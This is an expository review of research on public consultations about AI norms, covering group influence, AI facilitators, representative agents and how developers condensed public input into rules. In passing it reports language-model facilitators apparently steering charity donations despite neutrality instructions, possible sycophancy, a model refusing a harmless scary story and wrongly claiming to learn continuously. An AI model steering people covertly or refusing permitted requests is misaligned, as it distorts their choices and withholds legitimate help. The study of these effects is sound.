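In *Better Together* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 31 people in eight groups discussed whether the Austrian employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm is real, but the agency never put it into use. None of the participants had technical expertise. They could ask for 36 cards explaining how the system worked, and each group then had ten minutes to agree on yes or no. Members voted anonymously before reading the cards and again after the group's decision.

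In one group of four retired volunteers, three initially opposed the system. The fourth argued that even a flawed system was better than facing a counsellor who dislikes you. Another member said AI was coming whether people liked it or not, and the others gave way. One voted yes "not because I've changed my mind, but because I want an overall solution", and the last voted yes while still leaning towards no.

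This sounds like normative influence, which a private vote should reveal. But all four said yes in the anonymous vote that followed, even though two of them had voiced reservations minutes earlier. The argument about counsellors may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. They may also have cared little, since they were retired and the system would never assess them.

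In another group, of five jobseekers, the anonymous vote did differ from the group's joint answer. Four members had supported the system at first and three still did afterwards, but the joint answer was no. Across all eight groups, 7 of the 31 participants privately gave a different final answer from their group's. At least one of them had argued for that view openly, so not all of them had hidden their disagreement.

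The four volunteers show that a minority position can win because people want to agree, but a single group is very weak evidence of how often this happens. The study also can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having to agree, because every group that discussed the system had to give a joint answer, and the 12 other people interviewed made the same decision alone. The researchers hesitate to call the volunteers' case groupthink, a term for groups that value agreement over scrutiny, because the members openly expressed doubts.

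The same study contains something close to a hidden profile. In a group of staff and volunteers from a civil society organisation, one member studied how the algorithm weighted different facts about a jobseeker and found that it favoured men and counted caring duties against women only. That member told the others, and three of the four, including the one who had studied the weights, switched from yes to no. The decisive information came out in this group because one person had looked for it, whereas the retired volunteers had access to the same cards but paid little attention to those on the weights.

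### When does speaking more bring more influence?

Unequal speaking time changes a group's average view only if the people who speak most lean the same way. Suppose four people start at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the scale from 0 (always answer) to 10 (always refuse), and discussion brings them all to the average of their starting positions, weighted by each person's share of the talking. With equal shares, they end up at 5. If the person at 8 does 40% of the talking and the others do 20% each, they end up at 5.6. But if the people at 2 and 8 do 40% each and the other two do 10% each, the group ends up at 5 again.

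This may partly explain why the Myanmar leaders had a consistent effect and the talkative young Americans did not. The leaders all pulled towards the position of one organisation, while men and graduates probably disagreed among themselves about electoral reform. The Americans also had briefing materials and experts to rely on.

Influence depends on more than speaking time. The Myanmar leaders who most resembled elected union presidents in personality and background shifted workers' views at least as much as the other leaders did, while giving the workers more room to speak. People seem to gain influence by offering something definite, such as a figure or a fact, when the rest of the group is unsure and can't check it.

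Those conditions are common in discussions of AI. A participant might confidently claim that a chatbot can't tell a dose printed in a leaflet from a doctor's instruction. Even if wrong, that claim could end discussion of the carer's proposal, as a facilitator's offhand answer could, because few of the others would know enough to challenge it.

Schmude and colleagues saw some signs of this. In the civil society group, another member thanked the person who had studied the weights for working through the "math problem". The researchers note that the discussion might have gone very differently if that person had argued for the system. In the two groups made up mainly of jobseekers, the people whom the algorithm would have scored, some participants gave up on the technical material. One said, "I'm too stupid for that", and another felt that everything had already been said.

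A few remarks in small groups are weak evidence that technical confidence matters more on AI than on a topic like tax policy, where some participants also know far more than others. A good expert panel could narrow this gap in knowledge. But people who lack technical confidence may know best how a rule would affect them, and if they fall silent, the group loses the knowledge the developer asked for.

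## Does an AI facilitator remove the problem?

An AI facilitator removes some of the ways a human can influence a group, but leaves others and can add new ones. In a Finnish experiment, simple software that queued speakers and timed their turns led to much the same changes of opinion as human facilitators. The evidence on language models, which do more than manage turns, is mixed. In one experiment, a model led groups to share more facts, but their decisions were no better. In another, models seem to have changed how groups divided real donations.

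Those groups discussed drug policy, host cities and charities. None of the studies below tested a developer's own model facilitating a discussion about how that model should behave.

### From speaking queues to language models

*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which more than 30,000 people used between 2018 and 2025. Groups of 8 to 15 people talk by video. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets 45 seconds, and someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds. A participant who has been silent for about three minutes gets a private message inviting them to speak. Participants can call an anonymous vote on moving to the next topic, and the software moves them on anyway once they overrun by 20%. The platform doesn't summarise, correct false statements or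 give opinions.

This software has run several consultations on AI, including Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI (about 1,600 participants in four countries), its 2024 forum on AI agents, and the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum on the same subject.

The organisers still decide what the software displays. For each proposal, it shows participants arguments for and against that the organisers approved in advance, and some of its private messages suggest the argument the group has discussed least. This helps a group that has neglected one side, but the software never prompts anyone to discuss an argument missing from the list. Omissions therefore affect every group, as they would in a slanted briefing booklet.

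Applying the same rules to everyone does not produce equal speaking time either. In Shaping Our Future, which ran on this platform, men and graduates did more of the talking. The platform's designers had considered a weighted queue that would have been slightly more equitable, but chose a simple one that participants could understand.

A language model can summarise, ask follow-up questions and challenge a group that agrees too quickly. Wang and Dow (2026), in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, distinguish three roles for it: a tool that privately suggests questions to a human facilitator, a co-host that posts summaries or invites quiet members to speak, and a host that runs the whole session. Drawing on related research, they expect the risks to grow with the model's authority. Participants may treat a co-host's summary as the official version and stop disagreeing with it, and they may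 defer more to a voice than to text they can ignore. A host that misunderstands a comment can misdirect the whole discussion.

### The case for software

The most obvious advantage of an AI facilitator is cost. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. At those rates, facilitators for 24 groups would cost $72,000 to $144,000 over a weekend. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that AI could extend deliberation to far more people because each additional participant requires computing power rather than staff time, and computing keeps getting cheaper. They want AI to support citizens' judgement, not replace it.

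Software can also treat groups more consistently than human facilitators, one of whom might dwell on overdoses while another hurries through them. Organisers can test its instructions beforehand and publish them, which they can't do with a person's habits. But a language model given the same instructions will say somewhat different things in each group.

Finally, an AI facilitator has no career to protect and no social motive to keep the session pleasant, but the company that supplies it may have a large stake in the outcome. Using the same model for every group makes facilitation more consistent, but it also means that any leaning the model has can reach all of them.

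### Finland: software against human facilitators

In 2023, Finland held a Deliberative Poll with its parliament, called the Citizens' Parliament, that compared software with human facilitators. According to Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, the organisers randomly assigned 671 people to one of three settings: face to face with a human facilitator, on Zoom with a human facilitator, or online with automated facilitation. Groups of about ten discussed citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices.

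Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament* that support for legalising cannabis rose and support for cutting fuel taxes fell. Herne and Grönlund found slight differences in how far opinions moved, but concluded that the setting did not affect the outcome overall.

This result is reassuring about human facilitators as well as software. If the human facilitators had all been nudging their groups towards legalising cannabis, the groups without them should have moved less. It also fits Farrar's finding that whether facilitators were active or passive made no difference on average.

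But the automated setting used the Stanford platform, so the experiment provides little evidence about language models that summarise and ask questions. Like Farrar's experiments, it also compared only averages, which can hide opposite effects in different groups. With only a few hundred people in each setting, it could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* that opinion changes would not differ between the settings. Two of them, James Fishkin and Alice Siu, helped shape the platform, so a replication by researchers unconnected to it would be useful.

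### Do groups use the facts a model draws out?

A language model can track who has contributed and ask the others what they know. Alsobay and colleagues tested whether this helps with a hidden profile. They recruited 1,475 people for 281 groups. Each group of five had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. One city was clearly best on all 30 facts combined, but each member's own facts favoured another.

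The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message at the start encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a sixth participant as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities.

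| Share of groups | No facilitator | One message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| The group would have chosen it by counting the good and bad points mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator, and about two and a half more than groups with a human one. A likely reason is that GPT-4o called on people directly more often, addressing a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

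The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The differences in the second row could all be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o compared with no facilitator runs from about 23 points worse to 6 points better, so the experiment rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

The last row helps explain why. Many groups had mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still chose a different one. Their choices were more closely tied to facts about the city they had first favoured than to facts about the alternatives. In the medical-advice consultation, a model might well get the pharmacy assistant to share what she knows, but a group that arrived opposed to giving out doses could still give her information too little weight.

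The human facilitators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o draws out more than a trained professional would. GPT-4o's messages were also much longer, averaging 79 words compared with 9 for the human facilitators.

### Dividing real donations

Unlike Alsobay's task, questions about norms often have no best answer, so it matters more whether a facilitator changes which option a group prefers. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind experiments on this question, with 879 participants in total (a few people took part twice).

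Participants worked in groups of three for three rounds. In each round they privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the division by text for up to five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. The researchers then donated $7,200 according to the final answers. Groups that agreed more closely had more say in how this money was split, so participants had a reason to converge.

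The first experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini under the same short instructions. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT, which also wrote the most, at more than 500 words each per discussion. The three humans together wrote about 100 to 120.

The second experiment, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with no facilitation. The summarising facilitator restated people's views and suggested next steps. The principles-based facilitator had instructions to speak only when it detected a problem on a list, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons. The researchers told both to stay neutral.

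| Average | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement during the discussion (score from 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words written by the three participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

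Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either experiment. There was little room for an increase, because at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

The facilitators did seem to affect where the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering". Judging from the transcripts, they think facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, which made an unusual proposal look like an established option.

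Suppose one member of a group says the chatbot should refuse nine medical questions out of ten, and the facilitator replies, "So one option is to refuse 90% of the time." The group now has a number to argue about, even though the facilitator hasn't endorsed it. But repetition alone can't easily explain the donations, because the larger shift came with the facilitator told to intervene on specific problems, not to summarise.

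The evidence for steering is only suggestive. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not choose the sample size for it. Nine charities and two strategies gave 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance. Both results for the Global Fund for Women were well past the significance threshold (p < 0.001), but they share a comparison group. If the groups without a facilitator happened to be unusually generous to this charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced donations. Members of a group also tended to finish with similar allocations, so a test that treats each person as independent would overstate the evidence.

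When participants explained in their own words why they preferred a facilitator, they mentioned inclusivity more than any other theme, in 196 comments across the two strategies. Yet scores for feeling heard were no higher with a facilitator, and participation was no more equal. Parisi and colleagues also write that people trusted the process more in the conditions where steering occurred, but their questionnaire did not ask about trust, so this claim seems to rest on participants' preference for having a facilitator. People can evidently like a facilitator that hasn't made the discussion fairer, so satisfaction scores aren't good evidence of neutrality.

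Five minutes is very short for a deliberative consultation. With more time, participants might counteract a facilitator's influence, or the facilitator might have more opportunities to exert it. The experiment also had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether one would have shifted the donations more or less than Gemini did.

Newer AI facilitators intrude less. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a model generated a human-readable rulebook from hundreds of facilitated conversations. In 154 new groups, a facilitator using these rules wrote 29% fewer words than facilitators with hand-written instructions had in an earlier study. Participants felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction. The researchers did not randomly assign groups to the two versions, so part of the improvement may reflect differences between the participants. They measured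 whether groups agreed and how people felt, which would not show whether the facilitator had steered the group.

### When the model is also the subject

Suppose the developer in the medical-advice example uses its own chatbot to facilitate all 24 groups. The developer has trained the chatbot on its existing behaviour specification, which calls for caution about doses. The chatbot might remind everyone to consult a doctor when the carer describes her mother's medicines, but thank the retired surgeon for raising an important point when he warns about overdoses. The current rule could then become the group's starting point even if nobody at the company planned it.

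Participants will also ask the facilitator about itself and will probably assume that it describes its own abilities accurately. A human facilitator can get such questions wrong too, but one model could give the same wrong answer in every group.

An AI facilitator is also an example of the technology that participants are setting norms for, so their experience with it may affect the norms they choose. People who have spent two hours with a patient, helpful chatbot may be more willing to trust it with medical questions, while people it has irritated may want tighter limits. Either reaction could be reasonable, but it would partly reflect how well the model runs a meeting. If the developer uses the resulting norms to train its next model, and that model facilitates the next consultation, an early bias could reinforce itself.

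The direction of such a bias isn't obvious. The company might gain from fewer refusals because a more helpful chatbot attracts users, or from more refusals because they reduce its legal risk. It might also gain if participants approve of what it already does.

Developers can tell a model to be neutral. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, instructs a model that guides private reflection not to argue for or against a policy or imply that one position is more reasonable. But Parisi's facilitators were also told to be neutral, and the donations apparently still shifted.

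A direct test would randomly assign groups to be facilitated by the developer's model or a competitor's, with the same instructions, and compare the groups' views on norms in which the developer has a commercial interest. No one has published such a test, so the concern about a conflict of interest is well founded, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### How models shift opinions about chatbots

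The closest evidence comes from *DeliberationBench*, which compares a language model's influence on users with the opinion changes in earlier Deliberative Polls. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans gave their views on policy proposals before and after a one-to-one chat with one of six models. A quarter of them formed a control group and talked about travel instead of the proposals. Just over half the proposals concerned chatbots and came from Meta's 2023 forum, and one of the six models was Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

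Proposals that had gained support in the Deliberative Polls also tended to gain support in the chats. This held for proposals on both chatbots and American politics, and there was no sign of it in the control group. The models might therefore give people some of the same reasons they would hear in a good discussion.

However, opinions became less spread out in the polls, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. Neither happened in the chats. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that models tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), whereas other participants are more willing to disagree.

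The six models had very similar effects, so there was no sign that Llama pushed people towards views that suit Meta. But this is only weak reassurance. With six models and twelve topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to detect a modest bias. The benchmark also takes Meta's own forum as its standard for the questions about chatbots, so if the forum's remit or briefing were slanted, moving people towards that slant would count as good influence. And the models were discussion partners for individuals, whereas a facilitator says less about the issue but influences who speaks and what the group discusses.

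### Agents that speak for participants

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents take part in consultations in people's place. An agent would interview each person and then argue for their views in a discussion with other agents. People could then contribute to many more consultations, including ones that are too technical for them or rely on information a company can't make public.

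The researchers first ran thousands of discussions among agents representing simulated people. The agents divided a budget among priorities for AI safety, and another model wrote the final policy. An agent had more influence on the result if it was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or name specific figures. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those built on Mistral Large had less. So using agents might keep a retired surgeon's social status out of the discussion, but participants could still have unequal influence if some knew better how to instruct an agent or happened to get a more persuasive model.

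Agents may also agree too easily. When the researchers asked them to draft written policies instead of dividing a budget, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. A consultation that used agents to write norms could report a consensus that the people they represent would not have reached.

The researchers then asked 746 people to try three processes: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part directly. That figure comes from one questionnaire, and on the 10-point ratings agents closed only a little over half of the gap. The "direct"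 discussion involved one human and four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a conversation among people.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt theirs had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Even an accurate agent can't do everything a participant is meant to do in a deliberative consultation. The carer's agent could explain why printed doses differ from a doctor's instructions. But if another agent pointed out the danger for patients with kidney disease, the carer couldn't reconsider her view during the discussion, and her agent would have to guess whether she would.

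The experiment also came close to the conflict of interest described above. The researchers were mostly from Google DeepMind, and a Google model represented the participants and wrote the final policies on AI safety. The researchers tested how an agent's underlying model affected its influence, but not whether having a Google model write the policies biased them towards Google's interests.

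## What is lost when a discussion is turned into written rules?

Written norms tend to leave out the conditions that people attached to their views and the questions they disagreed on. Minority opinions also get less space, whether researchers or language models do the condensing. Some loss is intended, since a behaviour specification has to be short enough to apply. But whoever condenses the material decides what to leave out, and participants seldom get to check the result.

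The two best-documented cases, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, are about AI norms, but much of the evidence on selection rules and machine-written summaries comes from other subjects, such as protests and tariffs.

### Five decisions

Synthesis involves at least five decisions: which statements to admit, which to merge, how to reword them, how to rank them and where to cut the list. Suppose the notes from the medical-advice consultation contain "Don't help anyone take an overdose", "Give people the dose on the leaflet" and "Never contradict the doctor". An analyst who merges them into "Be careful with doses" has written a norm that nearly everyone would support, but the chatbot can no longer use it to decide how to answer the carer's question.

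When the analyst merges statements also matters. If she merges them before a vote, participants can at least reject the merged wording, but if she does it afterwards, nobody has voted on the final norm.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI* and are unusually open about where they had to use their own judgement.

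The first such point was recruitment. A survey company found 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced more spam. The filter probably excluded many people with little interest in AI. The researchers expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but someone can hear of ChatGPT with much less interest than it takes to read about AI and discuss it.

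The researchers then wrote 21 seed statements to give the first participants something to vote on, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the seeds reached the final document, alone or merged with similar statements, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's text. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have affected the outcome much, because participants added so many statements of their own. Participants also voted for the seeds that were included, and might have proposed the same ideas unprompted. Still, the researchers found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts, and some of that overlap came from the seeds.

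Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They voted without discussion, so they avoided group pressure, but the instructions still framed the task as writing rules for a chatbot that the company was going to build anyway.

The largest cut came during moderation, when the researchers reduced participants' 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Removing much of this material surely did no harm. But they counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so the same statement would raise a serious question today.

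Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), who include developers of Polis, acknowledge in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* that seeding and moderation can silence voices or bias results.

### How Polis ranks statements

Polis places people who vote alike close together on a map and then divides the map into opinion groups. In the Anthropic experiment it found two, with roughly two-thirds of participants in one and a third in the other. The researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the shares of each group that agree:

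consensus score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

The purpose is to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose 1,000 people in the medical-advice consultation fall into groups of 700 and 300 and vote on two statements:

- **X:** The assistant should never give doses for prescription medicines.
- **Y:** The assistant should give the dose printed on the leaflet, but never suggest a different one.

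| Statement | Agree in group of 700 | Agree in group of 300 | Total support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% (630 people) | 30% (90 people) | 72% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Y | 65% (455 people) | 65% (195 people) | 65% | 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.42 |

With the same votes, X ranks first by total support but Y does by consensus score, so the organiser's choice of formula determines which norm is ranked highest.

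Neither formula is neutral. Ranking by total support lets the larger group impose a rule that most of the smaller group doesn't support. The consensus score gives members of the smaller group more weight. If 30 more of them agreed with X, its score would rise by 0.09, compared with about 0.013 if 30 more people in the larger group agreed. This extra weight may be fair if the 300 people in the smaller group are patients who depend on the answer, and less fair if they only happen to vote alike.

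### Where to cut the list

The researchers had no natural cutoff for how many public statements to include, so they took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This kept the training comparable, but it meant that the length of the company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723. With two groups, a statement supported equally by both needed about 85% agreement in each, and a "pass" counted against it as much as a "disagree". A statement with 80% support in both groups would score 0.64 and fail. If the software had found three groups, the same cut-off would have required about 90% in each. In the medical example, X and Y would both have failed, and the constitution would have contained nothing on doses.

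Something similar seems to have happened in practice. One of the seed statements was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical advice. Anthropic's constitution had a similar principle, but the public's does not. A reader of the final document can't tell whether participants rejected the idea or four-fifths of them supported it.

Chance probably decided which side of the cut-off many of the closest statements fell on. If the 38,252 votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 votes, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. A score near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about ±0.1. The median score was 0.70, so many statements may have been that close.

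The rule also favours statements that are hard to oppose. Under the public's constitution, the model should prefer the response with "the most good qualities", the "most worthwhile" one and the "most acceptable" one. The constitution omits a statement putting the common good above individual rights and an opposing one putting individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups did not agree on either. Huang and colleagues conclude from the votes that people broadly agree about how chatbots should behave. They accept that people who agree on a general principle can disagree about how to apply it, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

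### Merging and rewording

After the vote, three researchers separately merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. Participants did not vote again on the merged text. One person had asked for the AI to reflect "both sides of the political spectrum". The researchers combined this with two similar statements into a rule that information should reflect "all sides of a situation", which is no longer limited to politics.

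Merging also hides how often people raised an idea. The researchers condensed ten statements about bias and objectivity into four, so that repetition wouldn't give the idea extra weight in training. That is reasonable if people repeated it only because they hadn't seen the earlier statements, but ten separate proposals may show that the public cares more about objectivity than about, say, creativity.

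The training method compares pairs of answers, so each principle had to begin with words like "Choose the response that". This turned absolute rules into matters of degree. The merged statement "The AI should never provide misinformation" seems to have become a principle favoring the response "least intended to provide misinformation". The new wording concerns intentions instead of forbidding false information, and it allows the better of two bad answers. Huang and colleagues tried to change as little as possible, and most of the 75 finished principles stay closer to the original statements than this one does.

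### What the public's rules did to the model

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which only the public's constitution addressed specifically.

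On survey questions about politics, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. This is probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people may want a chatbot that avoids politics.

Individual answers show that a short rule can apply more broadly than its author probably intended. One principle favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, while the other model wrote one. Whoever proposed the rule may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't frighten people, but had no objection to scary stories. Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model said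 it was continuously learning, while the other correctly said that conversations did not change it.

The researchers chose prompts that were likely to draw different responses from the models, so these examples don't show how often such problems occur. They also didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI avoided the problem of vague principles by asking about specific answers. In the survey it published in August 2025, about 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal behaviour is debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

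OpenAI chose the prompts and used models to generate the answers, so participants could not raise a subject the company had left out. Participants also never read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI had a model, the "Model Spec Ranker", rank the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings matched participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

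The 80% figure probably overstates how much people agree with the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the Spec leaves room for interpretation, and the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it resolved ambiguities. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the text.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the Ranker closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. Because the automated method is much easier to apply to large surveys, a bigger consultation might rely on it and lose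 more of this kind of detail.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against its safety policy, changes already under way and practical constraints. It adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. One concern was that more permissive rules could make mass political persuasion possible, a risk that someone judging a single answer has little reason to consider. This is a fair argument for expert review. But participants had no part in the review, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

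The Spec had received public input before this. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes by February 2025, although they did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later reused the August survey to build a tool for scoring models. They condensed participants' criteria from an average of about 15 per prompt to at most four, keeping highly rated ones that were compatible with each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the short version left out both a criterion for including relevant Islamic context and one for avoiding religious commentary. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives.

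They also tested what was lost by shortening the list, in a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new. The short and full lists predicted people's preferences almost equally well. With either list, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. Shortening the list therefore lost little information about what the typical participant wanted. Because the test averaged over everyone, it couldn't show what people with unusual views had lost.

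### Rules for choosing a few statements

Popularity is a poor way to choose statements when a report has room for only a few, because the most popular ones often appeal to the same people. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several selection rules on Americans' answers to questions about protest. They counted anyone who approved of none of the selected statements as unrepresented.

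On the two most divisive questions, picking the most approved statements left about as many people unrepresented as picking at random, or more. "Bridging", which ranks each statement by its support in the political group that likes it least, did better. Under this rule, Y (65%) would rank above X (30%). For lists of two or three statements, rules based on proportional representation worked best.

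When *n* people vote to fill a list of *k* places, the simplest of these rules covers any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve of the same statement. At least one of them must approve of something on the list. With 1,000 people and five places, a group of 200 who agree on a statement therefore can't be shut out completely. This guarantee is weak because it can leave 199 of them with nothing they approve of, so stricter versions also spread people evenly across the selected statements.

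The researchers themselves designed the rule that performed best on very short lists. Most of the votes were predicted, because each participant had voted on only a few statements, but the findings held up on complete votes from a British online assembly. The researchers have not yet tried the rules in a live consultation.

Proportional lists also suit reports better than specifications. A report to the developer can include both "never give doses" and "give the leaflet dose" as the views of two large groups. A model can't follow both, so somebody still has to choose one for the specification.

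### Summaries written by language models

A language model can condense thousands of comments in minutes, but it tends to favour common views. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, including tariffs, tipping and how AI had changed people's lives. They had 18 models summarise the opinions, then used a smaller model trained on 4,500 people's judgements to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

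Unusual opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest on average, and the gap appeared for every model. When the researchers compared randomly chosen opinions with the others, the gap was only 0.001, so chance doesn't explain the lower scores for unusual opinions. People who believed most Americans disagreed with them were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs.

These gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model's ratings have a correlation of only about 0.5 with human ratings. An average can also hide a more serious loss, because a summary that represents most unusual opinions fairly well can still omit the carer's distinction about leaflets entirely.

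It is less clear whether the order of the comments matters. Zhu and colleagues list order bias as a risk, but their tests of two models on up to 1,000 comments found no consistent advantage for any position. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that how well a summary covered a speech in a parliamentary debate depended strongly on when the speaker had spoken. This held for every model tested, and changing the prompt made no significant difference. The results may conflict because debates consist of long speeches that respond to one another, while Zhu's comments were separate survey answers. An organiser summarising transcripts therefore has more reason to worry than one summarising survey answers, and can check for an order effect by shuffling the groups' transcripts and running the summary again.

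Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in 2024, uses a language model to write a statement for a group to endorse. Participants write their opinions, and the model drafts several statements and predicts how each person would rank them. The group criticises the winning draft, and the model revises it. In the developers' experiments, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. That is encouraging, but people may also prefer a statement because it is too vague for anyone to object to.

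*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) objects that when a model writes a consensus statement, no explicit rule connects people's views to the text, so the decision is opaque and probably not reproducible. Voting has an advantage here, because anyone with the votes can recalculate a Polis score, but this covers only the ranking. Anthropic's researchers also merged statements by hand, and nobody could exactly reproduce that step either.

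### Following ideas through an assembly

Researchers can find out which ideas disappeared if they record everything people say. *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a three-day assembly on campus sustainability that the researchers held with 19 MIT undergraduates, each wearing a microphone. They used a language model to extract suggestions from more than 40 hours of audio.

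The model found 488 suggestions. The students drafted 29 recommendations, each of which needed 80% support to pass, and passed 16. The researchers then examined the 100 suggestions that differed most in meaning from any recommendation. Of these, 54 were concrete proposals, and the researchers judged 13 to be distinct, workable ideas that the assembly had overlooked. They regard most of the other gaps as signs of healthy discussion, in which people express priorities or drop ideas for good reasons.

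Thirteen is a rough figure, because the researchers looked closely at only 100 suggestions and judged for themselves which were workable. The students might not have adopted any of the workable ones. Still, the finding shows that usable ideas can be lost even in a small assembly whose members write their own recommendations.

Recommendations can also leave out people's reasons. The students first drafted "Divest the endowment from fossil fuels" and later added "within the next 5 years". One student had argued early on that selling too quickly could reduce funding for climate research and for lower-income students. The student supported the first version but moved to "neutral" on the second, after experts raised doubts about feasibility. Under the assembly's rules, a neutral vote had the same effect as a vote against. The university would not learn from the recommendation or the vote count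 that this student was concerned about speed and funding.

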